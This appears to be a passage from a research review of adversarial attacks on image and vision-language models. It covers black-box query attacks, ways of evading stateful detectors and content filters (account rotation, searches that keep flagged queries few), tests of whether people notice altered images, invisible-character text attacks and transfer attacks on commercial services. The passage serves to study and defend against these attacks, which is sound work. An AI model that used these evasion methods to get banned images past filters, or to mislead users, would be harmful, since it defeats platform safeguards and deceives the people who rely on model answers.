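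Adversarial training can make a network less accurate than an undefended one when images are changed in other ways. In an example in the RobustBench documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of images correctly under heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole image, which is very different from small, independent changes to each pixel value. This weakness could matter for a car's camera, which may well encounter fog more often than attacks. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of blur, noise and weather, so the weakness is limited to particular conditions.

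### Clean accuracy, data and cost

In Awad's tests, the adversarially trained targets averaged 64.3% accuracy on unaltered photographs, 14 points below the ordinary versions. Part of that gap may come from other differences in training, because the ordinary versions used ready-made weights that other developers had tuned. Sitawarin's team found losses of 11 to 18 points for the best adversarially trained networks of the same design.

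On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy on unaltered images has shrunk. Mądry's network lost about eight points, while the current record holder scores 93.68%, about one point below the ordinary network on the leaderboard. But the best ordinary classifiers now score close to 100%, so the record holder still makes several times as many mistakes on these images as they do.

The improvement required far more data than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The record holder was also trained on 300 million synthetic images made by a generative model. The theoretical results on data and model size had suggested that robustness might require this much data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, a 2024 conference paper, notes that attacking images throughout training makes adversarial training hard to scale up. PubDef avoids much of this computation because it can make its adversarial examples once,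 in advance. Its designers estimate that 50 passes through the data take about half as long as with standard adversarial training.

### How far more data and computing can go

Bartoldson and colleagues measured what each increase buys. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For ideal synthetic data, one of their formulas for the loss is

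loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. With good synthetic data, the best use of extra computing is to increase N and D at about the same rate.

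The network that held the previous record had 267 million parameters, too many for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more data with the same amount of computing, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network. A larger run then set the record of 73.71%.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that approaching this limit will be impractical. Reaching the team's estimate of human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the computing used to set the record. This would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The exact figure is very uncertain, because the prediction extends far beyond the measurements and assumes that training methods stay the same, while a better method could change the formula's constants. The evidence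 is stronger that scaling up today's method won't be enough by itself, because the gains were already slow within the range the team measured.

To find out why the predicted limit was below 100%, the team looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the record-holding model. Three people and GPT-4 labelled them. The people averaged about 64% accuracy, about 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. If people labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

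The team judged that 727 of the images no longer matched their labels. Some showed nothing recognisable, and about 39% of the 727 led both the network and most of the people to the same wrong answer. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Part of the residual error therefore comes from the benchmark, which keeps the original label even when the attack has made the image look like a different animal. Most of it is still the network's error, since people could identify the majority of the images that fooled it.

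The close match between the predicted limit and the human estimate is less impressive than it looks. All three people tested belonged to the research team. The attack was also aimed at the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed for human vision. Against a different network, AutoAttack would have produced different images, and the human score would have been different too. The images are also only 32 by 32 pixels, and Bartoldson and colleagues say the effect on other benchmarks needs further study.

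### From classifiers to vision-language models

These experiments tested classifiers, whereas many current products use vision-language models. A developer could in principle apply adversarial training only to the image encoder, the part that turns a picture into internal values for the language model:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖² ]

Here h₀ is the original encoder and h, with weights θ, is the new one. The training penalises any allowed change to a picture that moves the encoder's output far from its original position. The method needs no labels, and the language model could stay unchanged if the new encoder's outputs for ordinary pictures stayed close to the original's. The encoder would still have a training budget, and attackers could still use other robust encoders as surrogates.

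Djilani and colleagues left models such as CLIP out of their tests because work on making them robust was too new to provide a benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues note that researchers working on vision-language models have questioned whether adversarial training is practical at all, given the resources needed to make even a CIFAR-10 classifier moderately robust.

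## Experiments with attackers who can only query the model

In the tests of adversarial training, the most successful black-box attack used no surrogate. It sent images to the target and used the returned scores to adjust the next image. Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent this, so some operators rely on making queries less informative, more expensive or easier to notice.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

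An attacker who sees a score for every category can calculate the loss from them. To find how the loss responds to pixel value i, the attacker raises the value by a small amount h, sends the image, lowers the value by h and sends the image again:

slope for value i ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a change to value i alone. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, and 20 steps of PGD take about six million.

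Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut this cost by measuring the slope along random directions u, each of which changes every value at once:

gradient ≈ average over u of u · [ L(x + σu) − L(x − σu) ] / 2σ

The number σ sets the size of the trial change. Suppose the true gradient of the loss for a two-value image is (3, 4). Along the direction (1, 1) the loss has a slope of 7, which contributes (7, 7) to the average. Along (1, −1) the slope is −1, which contributes (−1, 1). The average of the two contributions is (3, 4), the true gradient.

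For a real image, the attacker uses far fewer directions than the image has pixel values, so the gradient estimate is poor. With 25 directions and a 299 by 299 image, which has 268,203 values, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about 0.01. But no direction's contribution lowers the loss, because a direction that would lower it gets a negative weight, which reverses it. The small increases in loss add up over hundreds of steps.

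Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255.

| What the target returns | Attack success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all categories | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top category and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top category only | 90% | 2.7 million |

In the last case, the attacker sees only the label and must build a substitute for the score. The attack starts from a picture of the chosen category, adds random noise to the current image 50 times and counts how often the model returns that category. A higher count means the image is further from the boundary. The attack with all scores would cost about $22 and the label-only attack about $6,500 at a price the paper quotes for one commercial service, $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500.

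### Searching without a gradient

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating gradients. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes, each raised or lowered by the full perturbation budget. It then picks a square at random, moves each colour channel in it to the upper or lower limit, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Each trial takes one query, and on ImageNet the untargeted version needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the best previous attack of its kind.

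An attacker who sees only the target's labels can start from an image that the target already gets wrong and move it towards the original photograph. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes small random steps along the decision boundary and keeps those that bring the image closer while the label stays wrong. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the original version needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and that later attacks cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In the paper's tests on an undefended ResNet-50, a label-only attack called RayS reached a median change of 8/255 after 328 queries. *ADBA* (2024) reports needing fewer queries than four earlier label-only attacks on six ImageNet models.

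The low query counts need to be considered together with how much the attacks change the image. Chistyakova and Pautov, whose attack trains a surrogate on the target's outputs, fooled a ResNet-50 on all 100 test photographs with about 488 label-only queries each. The largest change to any pixel value in a photograph averaged 0.153, or 39/255, far above the usual limits. HopSkipJump, a popular label-only attack, needed changes of 92/255 with about the same number of queries. They did not compare their attack with RayS, so its advantage over the earlier methods that need the fewest queries is unclear.

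### Why hiding the scores doesn't remove the errors

Hiding gradients or scores makes the inputs a model gets wrong harder to find, but the model still gets them wrong. In the 2018 experiment, hiding every score multiplied the median number of queries by more than 200 but lowered the success rate only from 99.2% to 90%. Label-only attacks then improved and needed fewer queries. Adversarial training reduces the model's errors, which is why the Square attack did much worse against adversarially trained networks.

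The Square attack is also unaffected by gradient masking. It compares the loss before and after a large change, so it doesn't matter if the loss is flat or jagged close to the image.

### Noisy answers and query limits

*Output Randomization* (2021) proposes adding random noise to the model's outputs. Suppose a trial change moves the loss by 0.001 in each direction, a difference of 0.002, and the noise gives each measured loss a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise in the difference is about 0.014, seven times the difference itself. An attacker can average 50 repetitions to reduce the noise to the size of the difference, but this takes 50 times as many queries. Making the trial change ten times as large instead raises the difference to about 0.02 without extra queries, as long as the loss stays roughly linear.

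Noise can protect against label-only attacks only if it sometimes changes the top category, which gives ordinary users wrong answers. Noise can still slow down an attacker who can make only a few queries, as noise added to the inputs did in the PubDef experiment.

A limit on queries has a similar weakness. One low enough to stop an attack that needs 300 queries will also inconvenience heavy users, and an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts.

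### Looking for runs of similar queries

Query attacks send many images that differ only slightly, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting this pattern by comparing each query with a record of earlier ones from the same account and banning the account when they were too similar. The detector was meant to work alongside a separate defence against transfer attacks.

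Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) objected in *Blacklight* that attackers can open new accounts and continue the attack. Their detector, also called Blacklight, compares queries across all accounts. It rounds pixel values coarsely, cuts the image into overlapping strips and converts each strip into a hash, a code that reveals nothing about the strip and changes completely if the strip changes. Rounding removes most small changes, so slightly different versions of one photograph share most of their hashes. Blacklight keeps 50 hashes per image and rejects a query that shares more than 25 with an earlier one.

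In tests with five attacks on four image datasets, Blacklight usually detected an attack within seven queries, although detecting the Boundary Attack took up to 48. When Blacklight rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. Against the 2019 detector, attackers who kept switching accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

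### The retest of stateful detection

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) retested four such detectors, including both of these. They noticed that an attacker can infer from a rejection that two images were too similar. Their method uses rejections to work out how far apart queries must be, then keeps that distance during the search. They added it to six existing attacks.

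On every dataset, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99% of the time or more against each of the three detectors that reject queries. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, the best attack's success rate rose from 0% to 100%, with an average of 10,551 queries. On CIFAR-10, the same attack needed about 1,540 queries, compared with about 900 for an undefended model. Feng and colleagues estimated that evading detection added between less than $1 and about $18 per image at commercial prices. Some combinations remained difficult. For example, the adapted Boundary Attack succeeded only 38% of the time against Blacklight on ImageNet. Ordinary attacks got past the account-banning detector without any special method, using between 2 and 21 accounts.

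A stricter threshold helped little. It raised Blacklight's false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The operator could return random answers instead of rejections to hide the signal the attacker learns from, but Feng and colleagues think an attacker could detect this from the pattern of answers. Random answers would also give a wrong result to an ordinary user who uploads the same picture twice.

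Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain why tuning has limits. They consider a detector that rounds every value and flags a query only if the rounded image matches an earlier one exactly. Let f be its false-positive rate and m the probability that the attacker's random change moves at least one value by more than half a rounding step. The detection rate is then at most

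1 − m · (1 − f)

For an image with 3,072 values, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can catch at most 99.8% of the queries if the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.1 rounding steps. At 0.15 steps, it can catch at most about 7%. Real detectors tolerate some mismatches and so fail less abruptly, but in experiments with Blacklight and a similar detector, spreading the queries more widely also forced a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. The wider spread makes the attacker's gradient estimate less accurate.

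*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia et al., 2025) still describes the 2023 method as a way to evade stateful detection. It adds that a firewall might detect the sudden rise in traffic.

### Queries that raise an alarm

Someone trying to get a banned picture past a content filter has a more immediate problem than the total number of queries. Every time the filter recognises the picture, the platform may restrict the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count flagged queries, those that the target puts in the category the attacker wants to avoid, and give them a higher price:

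cost = total queries × base cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag

In existing label-only attacks, at least half of the queries were flagged. In HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, most of the flagged queries came from single checks of whether a trial image fools the target. In RayS and the older OPT attack, most came from binary search, which locates the decision boundary by repeatedly testing the midpoint. With 1,000 possible positions, binary search takes about ten queries, and about five land on the flagged side. An attacker who starts on the safe side and moves one position at a time may need 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. Taking coarse steps and then fine ones is a compromise that takes at most about 63 queries, two of which are flagged.

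The table shows the results after they rebuilt four attacks around the one-flag search. The first three rows give the number of queries needed for a median Euclidean change of 10 on ImageNet, and the last row gives the number needed for a change of 8/255 to any value. The figures for the redesigned attacks are approximate.

| Attack | Total, original | Flagged, original | Total, redesigned | Flagged, redesigned |
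|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 1.7 million | 686 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 520,000 | 840 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 1.1 million | 610 |
| RayS | 328 | 244 | 390 | 103 |

OPT is the oldest and least efficient of the first three attacks, but it beats Sign-OPT when only flagged queries are counted. OPT measures the distance to the boundary in every direction it tries, and the new search needs only one flagged query per measurement. Attacks that use scores do badly by this standard because they start from the banned image and nearly all their queries are flagged.

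The ranking also depends on the price of an unflagged query relative to a flagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate this ratio at between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000, based on Facebook's and Twitter's published rules. The redesigned HopSkipJump is cheaper than the original at the lower ratio, but almost twice as expensive at the higher one because it makes a million extra queries. The redesigned RayS is cheaper than the original at both ratios.

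They also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the redesigned one needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. If a platform restricted an account after seven violations, as Meta does, the original attack would need about 25 accounts and the redesigned one about 12. The changes to the images were noticeable, at 32/255, partly because a real service accepts only whole-number pixel values and the attack can't measure finer differences.

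### Compression, detectors and human eyes

An attack can need few queries and still produce an image that is useless outside the laboratory. Panebianco and colleagues compared their own attack, ECLIPSE, with three other attacks that use scores. Each attack altered 150 pictures of cats until a classifier labelled them as dogs. The researchers then compressed the altered images as JPEG files, trained a detector to recognise them from their wave patterns, and asked 127 people how altered they looked. The detector column gives the chance that the detector ranks an altered image as more suspicious than an ordinary one, so 0.50 is equivalent to guessing.

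| Attack | Survived JPEG | Automatic detector | Judged unaltered or only slightly altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82.3% |
| Square | 15.3% | 0.96 | 8.9% |

Square was among the fastest attacks, but its initial stripes left fine patterns that the detector flagged, and people also noticed its changes. SimBA-DCT's changes were the hardest for people to see, but they almost never survived compression. ECLIPSE did better overall but took a median of 8,125 queries.

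The paper's conclusion reports that ECLIPSE succeeded after compression in 89% of cases. That figure is the share of images whose "dog" score fell by less than 0.3. Only 18.7% passed the stricter survival test, which required a fall of less than 0.05. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score passes 0.5, so even a moderate fall can undo the attack.

The compression test probably understates what a query attacker can do, because the compression came after the attack was finished. If a service compresses every upload before classifying it, its answers reflect the compression, and the search adapts to it. The survey used a smaller budget than the other tests (0.05 instead of 0.1), and its respondents were mostly under 30.

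### Costs that the query counts leave out

The published query counts mostly describe an attacker who works on one image, pays a fixed price per query and never loses an account. Feng and colleagues also average only over successful attacks, which leaves out the queries spent on failed ones. An attacker who needs only one of many images to work can abandon the difficult ones early, and may need fewer queries than the average.

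A pure transfer attack is developed on a surrogate and sends the target only the final image, so the defender has no run of similar queries to detect and no flags to count. However, it fails more often. A mixed attack, which uses a surrogate and also queries the target, can make those queries with less suspicious images. Of the 488 queries in Chistyakova and Pautov's attack, about 300 are the original photograph and ordinary pictures that resemble it, which a stateful detector would be unlikely to reject. Their targets had no such detector, so it is untested whether the remaining 190 or so would get through. Training a surrogate to imitate a content filter also requires sending the filter some banned material, which it would flag.

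How much a ban hinders an attacker varies most of all. Debenedetti and colleagues note that attackers can buy social media accounts, so 12 bans are a modest expense there, but they would be a much greater obstacle at a bank that ties each account to a verified identity.

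## Studies of whether people notice the changes

An attack that evades automatic detection could still fail if a person noticed something wrong with the image. Many papers dismiss this risk by calling the changes "imperceptible", usually without testing them on people.

### What "imperceptible" usually means

In most of this literature, a change counts as imperceptible if it stays within a perturbation budget such as 8/255. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured changes by this kind of pixel distance. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the distance matched human vision, and the rest gave no justification. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) says budgets are popular partly because they are easy to check, while studies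 with people are slow and expensive. It adds that, for images, researchers consider such distances a good proxy for human perception.

Experiments with people contradict this. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 399 people to label small images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by about the same amount but in a way meant to mislead people as well. The table shows how often each group gave the correct label.

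| Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4% to 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 0.1 (about 26/255) per value | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Staying within a budget therefore doesn't guarantee that a picture still shows the same thing, and a picture can exceed a budget and still look the same. In two of the paper's examples, a slight shift or rotation changed at least one pixel value by 87% of the full range. However, both CIFAR-10 budgets were more than three times the usual 8/255 (a Euclidean length of 6 is about 28/255 per value if spread evenly). Smaller budgets leave less room to mislead people, although a few hundred of the 8/255 images in the adversarial-training experiments no longer matched their labels.

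Sen and colleagues asked participants to press a key to strengthen a change to a photograph step by step, and to stop when they could just notice a difference. They analysed the responses of the 42 people who passed attention checks. In a picture of a cat, one change altered 288 red values scattered at random, and another altered 288 around the eyes. Half the participants had noticed the scattered change by the time each value had moved by 62, and the change around the eyes by the time each had moved by 37. Every pixel distance treats two changes as equal when they alter the same number of values by the same amount, so none can match human vision exactly.

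The size of the changed area also affects whether people notice a change. A small block in the middle of the cat picture became noticeable at a change of 35, while a much larger block became noticeable at 12. A limit on the largest change to any value does not account for this difference.

### Trying to pick out altered images

One attack can be much easier to see than another with the same budget. Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, ran four query attacks on a face-recognition model and asked online workers whether each face had been altered. Eleven people judged each picture. At one budget, the majority verdict was correct for 95% of the pictures in the Square test but only 55% in the SimBA test, which is close to guessing. Square always uses its whole budget, and its changes were on average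 more than twice as large as SimBA's.

Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that no attack both succeeded every time and escaped human detection, though one called Bandits came close. At the largest budget in the main comparison, it fooled the model on 99.8% of face pairs, and the majority judgement of human viewers was correct for only 54% of the pictures.

More recent studies differ on how visible a change of 8/255 is. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people photographs of birds, one at a time. Participants almost always missed changes of 1/255 but spotted most changes of 4/255 and over 80% of changes of 8/255. Zhao and colleagues told people to look for alterations made by M-Attack-V2, the researchers' own attack. Those participants flagged only 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and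 42% at 16/255.

The studies differed in their tasks as well as in their attacks and photographs. In the bird study, each photograph appeared five times, once unaltered and once at each of four strengths, so four out of five images were altered. Someone who answered "altered" whenever in doubt would have scored well, and the repetition made it easy to compare versions of the same photograph. In Zhao's study, half of the images were altered.

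People who know about adversarial examples can still miss the changes. *IAP* (2025) tested attacks that change one patch of a picture. It showed 28 people with a background in machine learning each altered picture beside the original. They identified 94.5% of the patches made by an older method but only 4.2% of those made by the paper's own method, which chooses the patch's position and colours to make it hard to see.

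Some attacks make large changes that are meant to look natural, such as repainting a wall, and set no limit on how much the pixels can change. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six of these attacks on 346 people. Participants rated each picture from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and half of the pictures in the main test were altered. An attack would count as imperceptible if the average rating of its images was within 0.2 of the average for real ones.

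| Attack | Images on which it fooled the network | Average rating, altered | Average rating, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (shifts colours) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv (recolours regions) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF (recolours regions) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion model) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP (diffusion model) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA (diffusion model) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

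All six attacks failed by a wide margin to go unnoticed. NCF fooled the network most often but was also the easiest for people to spot, while the attack that was hardest to spot rarely fooled the network. With AdvPP and ACA, participants were also less sure about the real pictures and took longer to judge them. Automatic measures of image quality were a poor substitute for participants' ratings, and a combined score ranked NCF as the best of the six.

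The target was an adversarially trained network, so the attacks probably had to make bigger changes. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) also notes that attacks leave visible marks when they have to work reliably on robust networks. Adversarial training may therefore make human review more useful by pushing attackers towards changes that people can see.

### Noticing, being fooled and being influenced

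A person can notice an alteration and still read the picture correctly, as when someone sees a scatter of grey marks over a 4 but still reads the 4. Early work sometimes confused noticing a change with misreading the picture. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people viewed digits and still recognised nearly all of the altered ones. According to Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, the researchers took this as evidence that people could not perceive the changes.

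*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether changes designed for networks also mislead people. The researchers used ten networks as surrogates, at least half of them with an added layer that imitates the blurring in the eye. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and then chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The budget was 32/255, large enough to see. As a control, the researchers turned some of the changes upside down before adding them, which kept the amount of distortion the same but almost completely removed the effect on networks.

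Participants made more mistakes when the changes were the right way up than when they were upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design, matching participant numbers and probably the same data. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.66, so the difference was about two-thirds of the typical spread between results.

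Elsayed also asked participants to choose between "cat" and "dog" for images that showed neither, such as an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. Participants chose the attacker's label more than half the time, which poorer image quality can't explain. The preference was clear in fast answers but not in slow ones.

Elsayed and colleagues judged that the same images would generally not fool people with unlimited time. A later test partly supports this. When 50 people could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked, their error rate was 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the upside-down version. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the changes may simply have covered useful parts of the picture.

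The main experiments used smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. In one of them, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph. For instance, one copy was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", though the photograph contained neither. Asked which copy looked more like a cat, participants picked the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, by 5 to 7 percentage points on average. At 2/255 they picked it 52% of the time, with an effect size of 0.18. A network that had not been used to make the changes picked it 85.3% of the time.

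Those participants were influenced, but few could have been fooled. A rate of 52% is only two more choices in a hundred than chance would give, on a question with no sensible answer. When people labelled single altered images, they made relatively few mistakes even at 16/255. Being influenced doesn't mean they noticed an alteration, because a slight preference can appear in the averages without anyone being aware of it.

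Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can guess a network's mistake. Five of their eight experiments used abstract patterns that a network had labelled as objects. Given the network's label and a random alternative, 200 people chose the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With altered handwritten digits, 89% of participants did better than chance at guessing which wrong digit the network had read. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. With different images and alternative labels, agreement fell almost to chance. In either case, people can predict that a network will call a golden blob a bagel without believing that it is one.

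The perception experiments are also relevant to the inevitability theorems, which apply to people as well as machines. People seem to share some of the networks' sensitivity, but it rarely changes their answers. The experiments don't establish how robust people are in the worst case, because they tested only transfer attacks. Every image was made using networks and then shown to people, since nobody can compute gradients through a human brain. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that people with unlimited time might be highly vulnerable to changes that networks can't be used to find.

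### Invisible characters and reworded text

Some changes to text are invisible to even the most skilled reader. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes an attack by Boucher and colleagues that uses the difference between the characters a computer stores and the ones it displays. The attacker can replace a Latin letter with an identical-looking one from another alphabet, or insert characters that have no width. Other codes reverse the displayed order of letters, or hide a letter on the screen while leaving it in the file.

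A language model processes the stored characters. If an invisible character splits "free" into "fr" and "ee", a spam filter may receive fragments it doesn't associate with spam, while the reader still sees "free". The attacker needs only the model's scores to search for the few insertions that most lower the score of the correct answer. *Fall of Giants* (2021) lists 24 characters that could be used this way. It also describes a 2018 phishing campaign that put zero-width characters inside malicious web addresses to get past Microsoft's email protection.

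Human reviewers can't see invisible characters, but a simple program can find or remove them before the text reaches the model. The program has to allow for legitimate uses, since some emoji and scripts such as Persian use a few of these characters.

Attacks that replace words are hard to hide, because any reader can see the new word. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) asked 378 people to assess more than 3,000 original and altered texts, covering nine published attacks. Participants identified 60.3% of the altered texts as changed by a computer, and could often point to the exact word. The study also distinguishes between a text sounding natural and keeping its meaning. Meaning matters because if an attack turns a favourable film review into an unfavourable one, the model is right to change its answer.

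### Ten altered images in a million

Even a good reviewer has trouble finding rare attacks. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 images are altered, and that a reviewer catches 90% of altered images and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. The reviewer finds 9 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms. If p is the share of images that are altered, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged images that are really attacks is

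p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

Here, 0.09% of flags, or about one in 1,100, are real attacks. Catching all ten attacks would barely change that share. For half of the flags to be real attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000.

A second reviewer could check everything the first one flagged. If their mistakes were independent, about 8 attacks and 100 false alarms would remain. In practice the same odd but genuine photographs would probably mislead both reviewers.

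Checking images by eye also takes a long time. Fazlija's participants spent about 18 minutes on 106 images, including instructions, or roughly 10 seconds each. At that rate, a million images would take about 2,800 hours. An AI model could do the first pass more cheaply, but in the same study GPT-4o gave a neutral or negative rating to 4.2% of real photographs, or about 42,000 in a million. It also missed most of the AdvPP images. Newer models may do better.

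A reviewer could compare the model's answer with the picture instead of looking for signs of tampering. This works even if the change is invisible, because a dog labelled "cat" is wrong whatever the cause. A model with 99% accuracy makes about 10,000 ordinary mistakes in a million images, and the ten attacks would still be mixed in with these, but the mistakes are worth correcting anyway. But someone would have to look at every image.

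In many systems nobody inspects the input before the model acts, so an attacker doesn't need to hide the change. A driverless car has to respond to its camera at once, and a content filter exists partly so that people don't have to look at everything. Sen and colleagues note that the usual reason for keeping changes small depends on there being an inspector who screens suspicious inputs before they reach the classifier.

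Review is much more useful when volume is low and attacks are common. If 10 of 1,000 loan applications contain an altered identity photograph, the same reviewer catches 9 and raises about 10 false alarms, so nearly half of the flags are real. For large loans, checking 19 applications again is worth the effort. Review also suits conspicuous attacks. Sharif and colleagues give the example of airport staff, who can stop a person wearing an obvious disguise. Redgrave and Czajka argue that, after an attack, an operator can usually trace a failure caused by a visible change and learn from it.

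### Paid volunteers and trained reviewers

Most of these studies used online workers in sessions of a few minutes to half an hour. Many workers were not paying attention, and Sen and colleagues had to exclude 26 of their 68 participants. Trained reviewers might do better because they could enlarge a picture, compare it with earlier ones from the same customer or check where the file came from, and they would learn from confirmed cases.

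Reviewers would also face a harder task than the volunteers in one respect. Volunteers know that they are looking for alterations, have often just seen an example, and find one in at least half of the pictures. A reviewer who meets one attack in 100,000 images gets little practice and can reasonably expect the next picture to be genuine. The false-alarm rate the job requires is also too low for these studies to measure. Fazlija's collection contained only 2,966 real photographs, far too few to detect an error rate of one in 110,000.

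The attacker can also choose which picture to send, an advantage the averages don't reflect. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues noticed that changes seemed easier to see on brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin, so an attacker with several photographs could pick a darker one.

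## Tests on commercial systems, incident reports and practitioner surveys

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers had downloaded or trained themselves. A commercial service hides its weights, its training data and how it preprocesses images, so an attack that works in the laboratory might fail against it. Since 2016 researchers have tested this by sending adversarial examples to commercial services. Many of the attacks worked, though the success rates depend heavily on how the testers defined success. There is much less evidence of criminals using such attacks.

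### Hosted classifiers and cloud platforms

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that MetaMind had trained for them and ran on its own servers. They trained a surrogate model on the classifier's answers, and 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made using the surrogate also fooled the classifier. Against similar classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, the figures were 96.19% and 88.94%. The researchers had chosen the task and supplied the training images, so they knew far more about these targets than an outsider would know about a finished product.

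In a 2016 study that introduced attacks on several surrogates at once, Liu and colleagues tested targeted images on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. This was a harder test because nobody outside the company knew its training data. Clarifai returned a label close to the intended one for only 2% of images made on a single surrogate, compared with 18% of those made on several.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) ran a much larger test on the major cloud platforms to find out whether conclusions from laboratory models held there. Examples made on surrogates still fooled the platforms, but several finer conclusions did not hold. Demontis and colleagues had found that simple surrogates were better on average, but simplicity did not reliably help on the cloud platforms. No surrogate design was best everywhere either. Mao and colleagues also argue that the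 "similarity" of two models, which several explanations of transfer rely on, is not a well-defined quantity. An attacker therefore can't tell in advance which surrogate will work best on a given service, which is another reason to use several.

### Six production models

A wrong label from a photo classifier rarely does much damage, but people now ask vision-language models whether a news photograph is genuine, whether a medicine is safe or which watch to buy, and many of them believe the answers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) tests how an attacker could exploit that trust. The attacker alters an image so that the model mistakes it for something else and gives the user a false answer, which the user may believe because it comes from the model. Safety training doesn't prevent this, because the answer would comply with the model's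 rules if the model had identified the image correctly.

The researchers made their adversarial images on public CLIP encoders, using PGD and the 2016 method of attacking several surrogate models together, and usually limiting the perturbation to 8/255. They used only existing methods so that the results would reflect an attacker of modest skill. The targets were Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with image generators from three of the same companies. The table shows the larger evaluations.

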